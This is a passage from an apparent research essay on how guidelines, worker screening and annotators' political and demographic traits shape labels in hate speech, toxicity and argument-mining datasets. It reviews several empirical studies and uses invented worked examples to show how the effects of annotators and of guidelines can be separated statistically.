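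*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) extended this work to online platforms. It analysed 210 instruction documents and drew on 55 interviews with workers, managers and requesters, mainly at three platforms operating in Venezuela and one company in Buenos Aires. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for a network of rules, practices and objects through which power operates. The two studies share some fieldwork and quote the same remark by the founder in Sofia, so they do not independently confirm each other.

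A Venezuelan worker referred to as Gonzalo labelled hateful posts on one of the platforms. He said that the instructions gave many examples but real posts were rarely so simple, and that the requesters would mark his work as wrong if he called something hateful and they disagreed. His example was "kick the latinos out", which he said a Latino would regard as hateful but the requesters would not. If Gonzalo adapted to their standard, the dataset would seem to come from annotators who were indifferent to hostility towards Latinos. Recruiting more Latin American annotators would not correct this as long as the requesters kept rejecting their answers.

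Workers had strong financial reasons to adapt. They typically earned about $20 a week on the platforms, and they put the Venezuelan minimum wage at around $1 a month in March 2021. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, and anyone banned before then lost the money. In one set of instructions, workers read that the requester valued their "individual opinion", and then that people who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid".

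Some workers also wrote guides in Spanish to pass on what they had learned to their colleagues. One guide, for a hate speech task, included advice on how to avoid being banned. A worker who followed such a guide could reproduce the requester's reading without ever having an answer rejected.

Miceli and Posada conclude that requesters' views of the world prevail in the data. A machine learning engineer at a German company told them that noise, meaning bad data, "is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Their interviews and documents are good evidence that requesters correct annotators and that workers have reasons to comply. But they can't show how many labels changed as a result, because neither study compared labels for the same items with and without the threat of rejection.

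The choice of interviewees also limits the conclusions. Miceli and Posada found the Venezuelan workers through social media groups where people exchange advice about tasks, so the workers they interviewed may have been unusually well connected. In Sofia, many annotators spoke too little English to explain their thinking in detail. When annotators called labels "self-evident", Miceli and colleagues took this as a sign that the annotators had come to accept the client's categories as natural, but some may have agreed with the client from the start. To measure the effect of correction, a requester could randomly choose which annotators receive feedback, then compare how both groups label new items.

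### Practice without gold answers

People may also change their judgements as they gain experience, even if nobody marks their answers. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in conversations aimed at adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. After training in the definitions, each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. A session after the first 30 dealt with questions and misunderstandings, but the researchers avoided example texts so that they would not influence particular judgements.

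On average, annotators kept only about 65% of their original technique labels when they saw the texts again. Their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, but their agreement with one another did not change significantly (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327). Alpha rose slightly among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and stayed at about 0.29 among the other annotators. If working with the same definitions had drawn everyone towards one reading, agreement should have risen more clearly.

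One reason Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators became more competent is that language models did better when they learned from the second set of labels. For instance, a model given 30 examples scored 0.536 instead of 0.521 on a measure of overlap with the labels from the main round. However, the annotators produced both the second set and the main round after the question session, so the second set may have matched the main round better because of what they learned in that session, and not because it was more accurate.

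This small study had no gold labels, so it can't show whether annotators moved towards the researchers' own reading. It also had no comparison group whose answers the researchers corrected. Still, it suggests that shared definitions and practice don't automatically produce consensus. Close agreement on a difficult task may mean that someone corrected or excluded the annotators who disagreed.

### When screening is justified

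Without screening, a dataset may contain a lot of careless work, and random clicks do not make it more representative of anyone's values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected people's preferences between chatbot answers in several countries. Annotators first completed ten training tasks. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase, and anyone who failed two or more lost their place. Over the whole project, the researchers removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple quality or performance checks.

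Training all annotators in the same interpretation is also legitimate when the guideline is prescriptive, meaning that the requester wants one rule applied. An annotator who labels a police car as an ordinary car in data for a self-driving system has made a mistake, and correcting it doesn't suppress an opinion. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that testing annotators against the designers' own gold labels suits projects in which annotators extend the designers' judgement to new cases. But the resulting agreement isn't evidence that people in general share the view behind the rule.

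The choice of gold questions determines what the test measures. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019), a study of how people perceive similarity, used 20 questions with very obvious answers and excluded anyone who got more than 20% wrong, which removed 7 of 60 sessions. It warns against excluding people whose behaviour doesn't fit the researcher's hypothesis. For preferences between chatbot answers, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) likewise recommends questions whose answers are highly certain.

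Expert answers can be uncertain. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, Li, Good and Su (2015) asked crowd workers to identify relations between drugs and diseases in 60 sentences that experts had already labelled. The workers' combined answer matched the experts' on 43. If a requester had used all 60 as gold questions with a 20% limit on errors, the crowd would have failed. But the crowd tended to disagree on the same sentences that divided the experts, so the researchers see disagreement as a sign of ambiguity in the sentences or the guideline.

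Before excluding an annotator, a requester can check which gold questions they missed. A careless annotator will miss obvious questions as well as disputed ones, while one who reads the instructions differently will usually get the obvious ones right. Keeping excluded annotators' labels makes this check possible and lets other researchers calculate how much the exclusions changed the positive rate.

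## How far annotators' politics moves labels under different guidelines

Requesters influence labels through their questions, examples and screens, and through their choice of which annotators to keep. Several studies have found that annotators' own politics and experience also affect the labels. But a gap between liberals and conservatives under one guideline may not appear under another, so a single measurement is weak evidence of how much annotators' values matter in general.

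### Evidence that annotators' politics matters

Maarten Sap, Swabha Swayamdipta and others studied annotators' beliefs and identities in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022). More conservative annotators in that study rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic, according to *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026).

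Effects like these can cancel out in the overall gap between groups. Suppose conservatives flag anti-Black posts at a rate 10 percentage points lower than liberals do, and posts in African American English at a rate 10 points higher. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the two groups would flag the same share of posts. A filter trained on the conservatives' labels would still let more racist posts through and delete more harmless posts in the dialect than one trained on the liberals' labels.

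*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports a similar result to *Annotators with Attitudes*. In both of its cases, one with images from the United States and one with Dutch texts, annotators' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels. The paper considers three remedies: adjusting labels for the annotator's identity, weighting them to match a target population, and modelling the subgroups separately. None of these changes the guideline, so none would remove a lean that the guideline had produced in every group.

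Annotators' political knowledge can affect their labels, as well as their political sympathies. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, asked people in the Netherlands and the United States to identify the political position expressed in a sentence. When a sentence did not state a position explicitly, people who knew more about politics were more likely to infer one, presumably because they could fill in what the sentence left out.

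Whether such an inference is a mistake depends on the guideline. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that a strict linguistic definition would require the label "not a stance" for these sentences, while a researcher studying how readers understand the news may want annotators to use what they know. The requester also controls some of the cues annotators see. In earlier research that van der Velden and colleagues cite, coders were more likely to read a sentence as favouring immigration if they saw it attributed to a left-wing party.

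### The same people, asked two questions

The largest of these studies, Chen and Lee's *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), lets us compare group gaps on two questions. It analysed 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board. An earlier research team had collected these ratings from 16,221 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Annotators rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether it should be allowed or removed, or that this depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted only "should be removed" as a vote for removal.

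Their regressions compare people who rated the same comment, holding other recorded traits constant. The table shows results from three of these regressions. An odds ratio above 1 means the first group was more likely to vote for removal.

| Groups compared | Difference in toxicity rating | Odds ratio for removal | Odds ratio for removal at the same toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.03 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
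| Lesbian, gay or bisexual people and others | +0.28 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Liberals and conservatives | −0.21 | 0.75 | 0.97 (not significant) |

Odds are the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no". If a conservative had a 33% chance of voting to remove a comment, an odds ratio of 0.75 would give an otherwise similar liberal about a 27% chance. That gap of about six percentage points is close to the largest difference that screen layout made to hate speech labels in the experiment by Kern and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the studies used different posts and the removal model could use only comments on which respondents disagreed.

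The conservatives in this sample were the stricter group on both questions, so a high positive rate in this dataset was not a sign of liberal annotators. The result may not apply elsewhere, since the respondents were younger and more educated than the American population and the earlier team had oversampled comments likely to be toxic, especially disputed ones.

The other two gaps, by gender and sexual orientation, depend on the question. Women rated comments as very slightly less toxic than men did but were more likely to want them removed, with a predicted probability of 33% compared with 30% for men. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents saw considerably more toxicity than others but were only slightly more likely to vote for removal. The removal question showed a larger gap by gender than by sexual orientation, the reverse of the toxicity question, even though the people were the same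 and the comments were largely the same.

The political gap doesn't change in this way. Among people who gave a comment the same toxicity rating, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to want it removed. Conservatives' greater support for removal therefore seems to come from seeing more toxicity in the comments, not from a harsher view of what should happen to toxic comments.

Everyone answered both questions about each comment, with toxicity first, so some respondents may have chosen a verdict to match the rating they had just given. That would make the two answers look more closely related than they are. The table above leaves out race because Chen and Lee's figures for it conflict. In their text, Asian respondents have a higher predicted probability of voting for removal than Black respondents (39% and 35%), but the coefficient in their regression table is larger for Black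 respondents.

Gaps of a few points can affect users when moderators come mostly from one group. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the respondents and calculated how much their removals reduced the average toxicity that each group perceived. A team matching the American population reduced it by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. A team matching Reddit's mostly male moderators reduced it by 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. The simulation did not vary the teams' politics.

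The simulation may exaggerate how well moderators protect their own group. Each comment has only about five ratings, so a group's average often depends on one or two people. The published formula appears to include the moderator's own rating in that average if the moderator belongs to the group. Moderators would then sometimes remove comments that count as toxic for the group because of their own ratings. Teams would look better at protecting people like themselves even if every group had identical standards. This problem would be worst for small groups, where the moderator may be the only member who rated the comment.

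### Strict groups and strict individuals

Maurer and colleagues analysed samples of the same ratings, along with three other datasets of harmful language. Their results seem at first to contradict the political gap. They took three random subsets of the shared data, each with different annotators and comments, and fitted a separate model to each. The models were meant to predict toxicity ratings from annotators' traits and attitudes and the language of the comments.

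Only two annotator characteristics had a clear effect in all three subsets: whether the person thought the comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Neither political affiliation nor any demographic trait did. Maurer and colleagues suggest that attitudes to a specific item may explain more of the variation in labels than broad demographic categories.

However, these attitudes are the same person's verdicts on the same comment, so they are closer to extra labels than to traits the person brought to the task. Including them in a model also makes the effect of politics harder to detect. If conservatives see more toxicity and therefore vote more often for removal, politics will add little to a model of toxicity ratings that already includes the removal vote. Chen and Lee found much the same in reverse, when the political gap in removal disappeared among people who had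 given the same toxicity rating. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the newer analysis doesn't show that politics is irrelevant.

Maurer and colleagues' method also makes weak effects hard to find. Their models considered up to 5,264 possible effects and pushed small or uncertain ones towards zero. The researchers counted an effect as surviving only if its 90% credible interval, the range that the model gives a 90% probability of containing the true value, excluded zero. An effect that fails this test may still exist.

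Maurer and colleagues' work is more persuasive on the difference between a strict group and a few strict individuals. They used part of POPQUORN, a dataset published in 2023 by Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens that includes offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments. Pei and Jurgens reported that annotators' age and gender affected the ratings. The part Maurer and colleagues used has 13,036 ratings from only 262 people, about 50 each. If three unusually strict people happen to be over 60, they add about 150 high ratings to the older group. If a model treats those ratings as independent, they may look like strong evidence about older people.

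Maurer and colleagues gave each annotator their own baseline for strictness, which Pei and Jurgens had not done. After that, no annotator characteristic predicted ratings by itself, and they think the added baselines may be the reason. Age still interacted with wording, since hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In another dataset, on hate speech, the effect of age depended on ideology, with older conservatives giving lower ratings than younger conservatives and older liberals giving higher ratings than younger liberals.

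The effects of annotators' values can also replicate in new annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly split a dataset's 4,309 annotators, who came from several countries, into two halves and analysed each separately. How much importance annotators placed on protecting others from harm predicted their toxicity ratings in both halves. Only about half of all the surviving effects appeared in both, though the annotators had labelled the same comments under the same guideline.

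### One set of sentences under four guidelines

All of these analyses compare groups under a single guideline. Testing whether the guideline affects the gap requires a crossed design, in which every group works under every version. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, and describe it as the first to examine how much social bias depends on how data is annotated. Argument mining trains systems to find arguments in text, and the researchers expected liberals and conservatives to disagree about which sentences contain one.

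The annotators were 1,013 Americans recruited through Prolific in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four guidelines and about ten of 600 sentences from web documents. Half of the sentences were about cloning and half about the minimum wage. Each of the 16 combinations of group and guideline had between 61 and 66 annotators, and every sentence received one label from each combination.

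The guidelines came from earlier argument-mining projects and became more demanding from the first to the fourth. The table gives the p-values from the researchers' tests of whether groups working under the same guideline answered differently.

| Guideline | What a sentence needs | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinionated claim, regardless of its relation to the topic | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
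| 2 | A statement that clearly supports or contests the topic | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 | Not significant |
| 3 | Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | ≤ 0.0001 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
| 4 | Evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.0001 |

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues plotted the share of sentences that each of the four groups accepted as claims or arguments, but did not publish the exact figures. The plotted shares range from roughly 40% to 70%. Every group accepted the fewest sentences under guideline 4. Under guidelines 2 to 4, men and conservatives accepted more sentences, and conservative men accepted the most. The largest gaps between groups were around 15 points. Conservative men were older on average, but a further analysis found no sign that age explained their higher rate.

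Individual sentences show how the guideline could matter more than the annotator's group. Four annotators, one from each group, judged whether "The White House proposed to increase minimum wages to $10.10" was a claim. Three said yes under guideline 1, but all four said no under guideline 4. They also all rejected a sentence under guideline 4 predicting that conservatives would "shout back that the idea is a job killer", though under guideline 1 the two women had counted it as a claim and the two men had not. With only one person per group, these examples are not evidence about conservatives or liberals in general.

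Cohen's kappa between the groups' labels was at most around 0.3. It was lowest between conservative men and the other groups, including conservative women. Guideline 1 had the smallest gaps in positive rate but also low agreement, so the groups accepted similar numbers of sentences but often different ones. A requester who checked only for a political gap in positive rates would have thought this guideline the safest choice.

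### Whether the guideline changed the gap

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that annotator bias is sensitive to task definitions. Their results support this, but less strongly than a column with one "not significant" and three small p-values suggests. The claim is that the gap between liberals and conservatives is larger under one guideline than under another (an interaction), but the published tests check only for a gap under each guideline separately.

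An invented example shows why this matters. Liberals and conservatives each supplied about 1,200 labels per guideline. Suppose that conservatives accept 3 percentage points more sentences than liberals under guideline 1, and 6 points more under guideline 2, with all rates near 50%. If the labels are independent, the standard error of each gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.25 / 1,200 + 0.25 / 1,200) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points

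The 3-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.14), so it isn't significant. The 6-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.003). But the interaction is the difference between the gaps, which is 3 points with a standard error of 2.9 points (p ≈ 0.30), so chance could easily have produced the change.

The tests also treat every label as independent, though each annotator supplied nine or ten. A standard correction divides the test statistic by

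1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between people. Nobody has published ρ for this experiment. With m at 9.5 and ρ at 0.1, the correction is 1.85. For a test with three possible answers, a p-value of 0.01 would rise to about 0.08, and a p-value of 0.0001 to about 0.007. The political gap under guideline 3 would therefore probably survive, while the one under guideline 2 might not. The tests also ignore the fact that both sides labelled the same sentences, which works in the opposite direction by making them more cautious than necessary.

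A single model with terms for guideline, politics, annotator and sentence would deal with all of this. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues planned to release the individual labels with the annotators' demographic details, so another researcher could fit this model without collecting new data.

Even a clear interaction between annotators' politics and the guidelines would not show which part of a guideline caused it. Under guideline 1, annotators accept opinionated claims in general, while under the other three they judge whether a sentence bears on the topic. Guidelines 3 and 4 also require backing for a claim. The guidelines differ, too, in how much they tell annotators what to do and how much they tell them what not to do. The researchers also had to adapt the guidelines, and they reconstructed guideline 3 from a description because the original was not public.

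Guidelines 2 and 3 also required annotators who accepted a sentence to choose whether it was for or against the topic, and the significance tests used these more detailed answers. Liberals and conservatives could therefore have accepted the same sentences and still differed significantly, if they disagreed about which side the sentences supported. Guideline 1 did not ask annotators to choose a side, which may be part of the reason it produced no significant gap. However, the plotted positive rates also show gaps under the other guidelines, so stance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

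In a pilot study on Mechanical Turk, liberal women accepted 71% of the sentences on average across the four guidelines, and conservative men accepted 46%. In the main experiment, conservative men accepted the most. The researchers warn against reading much into the pilot because it was badly unbalanced. Under guideline 4, for example, one liberal woman labelled all 600 sentences, so the rate for liberal women reflected only her habits. A few very productive annotators can create a political gap in other datasets in the same way.

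### What the models learned from each group

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also trained BERT on about 17,000 sentences from the original argument-mining corpus, leaving out the 600 they had relabelled. They compared its predictions with each group's labels. The table gives the F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

| Guideline behind the test labels | Liberal women | Liberal men | Conservative women | Conservative men |
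|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 63 | 62 | 59 |
| 2 | 67 | 66 | 67 | 65 |
| 3 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| 4 | 59 | 58 | 60 | 58 |

For this model, the guideline used to produce the test labels mattered much more than which group produced them. The best and worst groups are at most 4 points apart within each guideline, while the best and worst guidelines are 11 to 13 points apart within each group. Guideline 3 has the highest score in every column, as expected, because it is closest to the instructions behind the training data. Conservative men have the lowest or joint-lowest score in each row. In tests on a second model, differences between groups were significant only when conservative men were included.

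In another experiment, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues trained a small model on each of the 16 sets of labels, using one topic for training and the other for testing. When they tested models on labels the same group had produced under different guidelines, the average F1 score was 69 for conservative men, 61 for liberal men, 55 for liberal women and 53 for conservative women. The differences between conservative men and both groups of women were significant. The researchers connect this with conservative men's disagreement with the other groups.

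A simpler explanation is that F1 tends to be higher when more of the test labels are positive. If a model calls every sentence an argument, its F1 score is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the positive rate of the test labels, so it scores 57 at a rate of 40% and 82 at a rate of 70%. The highest score for models trained and tested on conservative men's labels was also 82. These models may have done well mainly because conservative men labelled sentences as arguments more often, so their scores are weak evidence of how distinctive or consistent this group's idea of an argument was.

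### Guessing the politics of an earlier team

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared their new labels with the original ones for the same sentences. Liberals' labels matched the originals best under three of the four guidelines. Under guideline 3, how closely the labels matched varied widely between groups. They infer that the original annotators were likely liberal and mostly female, and that conservative men were most likely underrepresented among them.

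The inference is possible but weak, because agreement depends partly on how many sentences each group accepts. Suppose the original team accepted 40 of 100 sentences. One new group accepts the same 40 plus 5 more, and another accepts the same 40 plus 25 more. Kappa with the original labels is 0.90 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. The first group matches better because it is nearly as strict as the original team, regardless of anyone's politics. Conservative men accepted the most sentences in this experiment, so they would match any strict set of labels poorly.

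The researchers also report that liberal women agreed more with the other groups than any other group did. Their labels would probably match those of many teams fairly well, including politically mixed ones. The original requesters may also have trained or corrected their annotators in ways that made them stricter. Similarity between labels can't identify who produced them, but a survey of the original team could settle the question.

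### Asking what other people would answer

If the task affects the political gap between annotators' labels, a requester may be able to narrow that gap without changing the annotators. Thorn Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tried asking annotators to predict other people's answers. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) explores the same idea, called "vicarious annotation", for offensive content.

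Their two experiments involved 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans. Participants first rated how far they agreed that a statement was an argument, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely), then estimated the average rating other participants would give. In the first experiment, they learned that the others were half Democrats and half Republicans. The table shows that experiment's median answers to two arguments typical of each party, such as "More guns equals less crime" for the Republicans.

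| Question and type of argument | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, Democratic arguments | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Expected average, Democratic arguments | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Own judgement, Republican arguments | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Expected average, Republican arguments | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

People were more willing to recognise a statement as an argument when it came from their own side, even though they were not asked whether they agreed with it. Asking them how others would answer nearly eliminated the gap. In the second experiment, which asked about Democrats and Republicans separately and averaged the two estimates, the gaps fell from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.01 each.

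The gaps in people's own judgements are larger than a requester should expect in ordinary material, because Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues kept only statements on which the parties clearly differed. They had tested 14 statements on 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans, and eight, including "I feel that a woman can do whatever she wants with her body", showed no significant difference. The test was too small to detect modest gaps, but it suggests that a politically charged statement doesn't always divide annotators when they have to classify it.

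A smaller gap between the parties did not always mean more accurate labels. The average judgement of the Democratic arguments was around 0.7, but annotators in both parties estimated it at closer to 0.55 because they overestimated how harshly Republicans would judge the arguments. Their estimates agreed partly because they shared this mistake. If a requester counted ratings above 0.6 as "argument", the median judgement in each party would pass, but neither party's median estimate would.

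With few annotators, this error may still be worth accepting, because estimates of others' answers varied much less than personal judgements. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues calculated that estimates came closer than personal judgements to the population average if a requester collected fewer than 19 labels per statement, or up to about 40 if all the annotators belonged to one party. Most requesters collect far fewer than 19. But the calculation used only four statements, and the requester must know beforehand which division matters and describe it to the annotators.

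### Reminding annotators of their own experience

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) took the opposite approach and encouraged annotators to think about themselves. Its 104 participants, in Canada and the United States, each rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). One post was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Half of the participants had relevant experience, such as having migrated, and half did not.

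Before labelling, 60 participants read a short scenario and discussed it with a language model, answering questions about their own connection to the subject. The model turned their answers into a first-person account they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without this preparation.

| Average harm rating | With relevant experience | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
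| No preparation | 2.88 | 2.68 | 0.20 |
| Conversation beforehand | 3.16 | 3.08 | 0.08 |

The conversation raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12, a bigger change than either gap between the groups. The gap appears to have narrowed, but Munir and colleagues report no test of this, and each cell contains only 22 or 30 people. Across both versions of the task, people with and without relevant experience did not differ significantly in their harm ratings. The groups are also defined by experience rather than politics, so a conservative migrant and a liberal migrant would both count as having experience of immigration.

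Munir and colleagues acknowledge that participants who had just discussed their lives may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm. But agreement fell (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.111 to 0.066), and it should have risen if everyone had acted on that guess. The change was clearest for posts about gender, where the average harm rating hardly moved (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it) but individual ratings spread out more.

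## How to divide a skew between annotators and instructions

If the gap between liberals and conservatives can grow or shrink with the guideline, neither the annotators nor the instructions account for a fixed share of a dataset's skew. To divide the skew, a researcher needs to know how each group would label the same posts under each guideline. Let m(p, g) be the positive rate of group p under guideline g. The invented rates below cover two groups and two guidelines.

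| Guideline | Left-leaning annotators | Right-leaning annotators | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| B | 35% | 33% | 2 points |

Most requesters have only one row of this table, because they write one guideline and every annotator works under it.

### With only one guideline

A single equation reproduces all four rates, in percentage points:

m(p, g) = 33 + 2 × Left + 7 × A + 8 × Left × A

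Left is 1 for left-leaning annotators and 0 for right-leaning ones. A is 1 under guideline A and 0 under guideline B. The last term is the interaction, which adds 8 points only when left-leaning annotators work under guideline A.

Now suppose the requester used only guideline A. Then A is 1 for every label, and the equation becomes

m(p, A) = 40 + 10 × Left

The 40 is the intercept, the rate when Left is 0. It includes the 7 points that guideline A adds for everyone, but nothing in the data separates them from the other 33. The coefficient for politics has risen from 2 to 10 because it now includes the interaction. A researcher who fits a regression to these labels will report that politics made a difference of 10 points and will be unable to estimate the effect of the guideline. Collecting a million more labels under guideline A would make both numbers more precise but still wouldn't separate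 the guideline's effect from the rest.

Adding a term for each post doesn't help either, and it can make an effect of the guideline look like a property of the posts. Suppose every example in the guideline concerns hostility to immigrants, and this raises the positive rate for posts about immigrants by 10 points in both groups. The regression will show that posts about immigrants are labelled hateful more often, and a researcher will naturally conclude that those posts are more hateful.

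The regression also misses a lean that all groups share, because it creates no gap between them. If a third guideline led both groups to mark 60% of the posts as hateful, the coefficient for politics would be zero.

Asking annotators more about themselves has the same limitation. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of how workers label sexist and misogynistic tweets, argues that linking questionnaire answers to labels reveals little about whether workers try to set their beliefs aside to follow the instructions, so it combines quantitative and qualitative methods. Interviews can help explain how annotators interpret a task, but measuring how far the instructions changed their answers requires a second set of instructions.

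### Why the order of the calculation matters

Suppose two teams label the same posts. The first uses guideline A and a pool that is 80% left-leaning, so its positive rate is

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48%

The second team uses guideline B and an evenly split pool, which gives 34%. To divide the 14-point difference, a researcher can start from the first team and change the guideline and the pool one at a time, but the result depends on which is changed first.

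| Order of changes | Due to the pool | Due to the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first (48 → 45 → 34) | 3 points | 11 points |
| Guideline first (48 → 34.6 → 34) | 0.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Average of both orders | 1.8 points | 12.2 points |

The effect of the pool is the change in the share of left-leaning annotators multiplied by the group gap. That share falls by 0.3, so the effect is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points under guideline A and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points under guideline B. The whole discrepancy comes from the interaction between pool and guideline. The order would not matter if the group gap were the same under both guidelines.

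Averaging over both orders, which gives the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention, but it hides that 2.4 of the 14 points arise only when both causes are present. It may be clearer to attribute 0.6 points to the pool alone, 11 to the guideline alone and 2.4 to the combination. Usually only one of the two orders matters for a practical decision. A requester who must keep guideline A should expect a more balanced pool to change the skew by 3 points, while one who has already switched to guideline B should expect a change of only 0.6.

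Guideline A may lead annotators to read contempt into harmless remarks, or guideline B may lead them to ignore contempt that a careful reader would notice, so the first team's labels are not necessarily 14 points too high. Neither guideline is neutral, and calling one the baseline only determines whether the other appears to inflate or suppress the rate. A small gap between groups doesn't make a guideline neutral either, since an instruction to label every post "not hateful" would produce no gap.

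### Randomly assigning guidelines

The most direct way to measure a guideline's effect is to write two versions and give each annotator one at random, as Kern and colleagues did with screen layouts. Any difference in positive rates beyond chance is then due to the version. In the invented example, an evenly split pool would show an effect of 45 − 34 = 11 points. An 80% left-leaning pool would show 13.4 points for the same two guidelines, so the result applies only to the kind of pool the requester recruited.

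The comparison also assumes that the annotators who finish each version are still comparable. If a long guideline drives impatient people away and a short one doesn't, the two groups will differ by the end even though they were alike at the start. In the experiment by Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, the survey software kept counting sentences assigned to people who had quit, so the researchers had to check the counts manually and recruit replacements. Replacements fill the gaps in the data but don't make the people who stayed typical of those who started. A requester should therefore report how many annotators dropped out under each version. Workers who discuss the task in online groups can also share one version's rules with people assigned the other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

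Random assignment alone gives one effect of the guideline for the whole pool. To fill in every cell of the table, the requester needs a crossed design like the one Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used, which identifies the guideline's effect on each group and therefore the interaction between guideline and group.

The gap between groups is harder to interpret because researchers can't randomly assign people to be liberal or conservative. Liberals and conservatives on a platform may also differ in age, education or annotation experience, and any of these could contribute to the gap. Recruiting equal numbers of each doesn't make the groups representative of liberals and conservatives in general. In the argument experiment, 86% of the annotators were college-educated and 75% were white.

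An interaction also takes many more labels to detect than an average effect. With n labels in each of the four cells and positive rates near 50%, the interaction's standard error is about 1 / √n. An 80% chance of detecting an 8-point interaction at the usual 5% threshold requires a standard error of about 2.9 points, or roughly 1,200 labels per cell. Detecting the guideline's 11-point average effect would take only about 160 per cell. These counts are for independent labels. If each annotator supplies ten labels and 10% of the variation comes from differences between annotators, both counts nearly double.

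### Retesting the same annotators

The requester can recruit fewer people by asking the same annotators to label the posts again under the other guideline. Each annotator's labels are then compared with their own earlier ones, so differences in strictness between annotators don't matter. A retest also shows whether the new guideline changes nearly everyone's labels a little or a few people's labels a lot, which a comparison between separate groups can't show.

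Markiewicz and colleagues found that annotators change many answers on a second look even under the same guideline. A retest of a new guideline therefore needs a second group that repeats the task under the old one. Suppose the positive rate falls from 45% to 34% among people who switch to the new guideline, and from 45% to 42% among people who keep the old one. If repetition affects both groups equally, it accounts for 3 of the 11 points and the new guideline accounts for the other 8.

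Annotators may also keep applying the first guideline after they switch to the second. Someone who learned from guideline A that a sneer about a neighbourhood counts as hate may still label it that way under guideline B, which would hide part of the difference between the guidelines. The requester can check whether the order matters by having half of the annotators start with guideline B. If it does, the requester can still compare the two groups' first-round labels, because neither group had seen the other guideline yet.

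### Multilevel models

Whichever design a requester chooses, the labels will come in clusters, with many from the same person and several for the same post. A multilevel model deals with this by giving each annotator and each post its own adjustment:

log-odds of "hateful" = b₀ + b₁ × Left + b₂ × A + b₃ × Left × A + u + v

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The adjustment u is positive for an annotator who labels more posts "hateful" than other annotators in the same group do under the same guideline, and v is positive for a post that receives more "hateful" labels than other posts. Treating these adjustments as random draws, usually from a normal distribution, gives a more realistic margin of error for the interaction, b₃.

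If every annotator worked under the same guideline, a multilevel model can't separate b₂ and b₃ from the other terms, and neither can the simpler regression. The formula also assumes that a guideline changes the log-odds equally for every post, which is doubtful. A clause about implied contempt should affect the post about the street going downhill much more than a post full of slurs. A researcher can let the guideline's effect vary between posts, but this takes more labels per post.

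Whether the guideline and annotators' leaning interact can also depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as an odds ratio. Under guideline A, the odds of a "hateful" label are 1.5 times as high for left-leaning annotators as for right-leaning ones. If a very strict guideline lowered the right-leaning rate to 3.4% and the odds ratio stayed at 1.5, the left-leaning rate would be 5%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 1.6, which is an interaction in percentage points but not in a model that uses odds. In the invented table, the interaction exists on both scales. If the odds ratio were still 1.5 under guideline B, left-leaning annotators would mark about 42% of the posts as hateful, but they mark only 35%.

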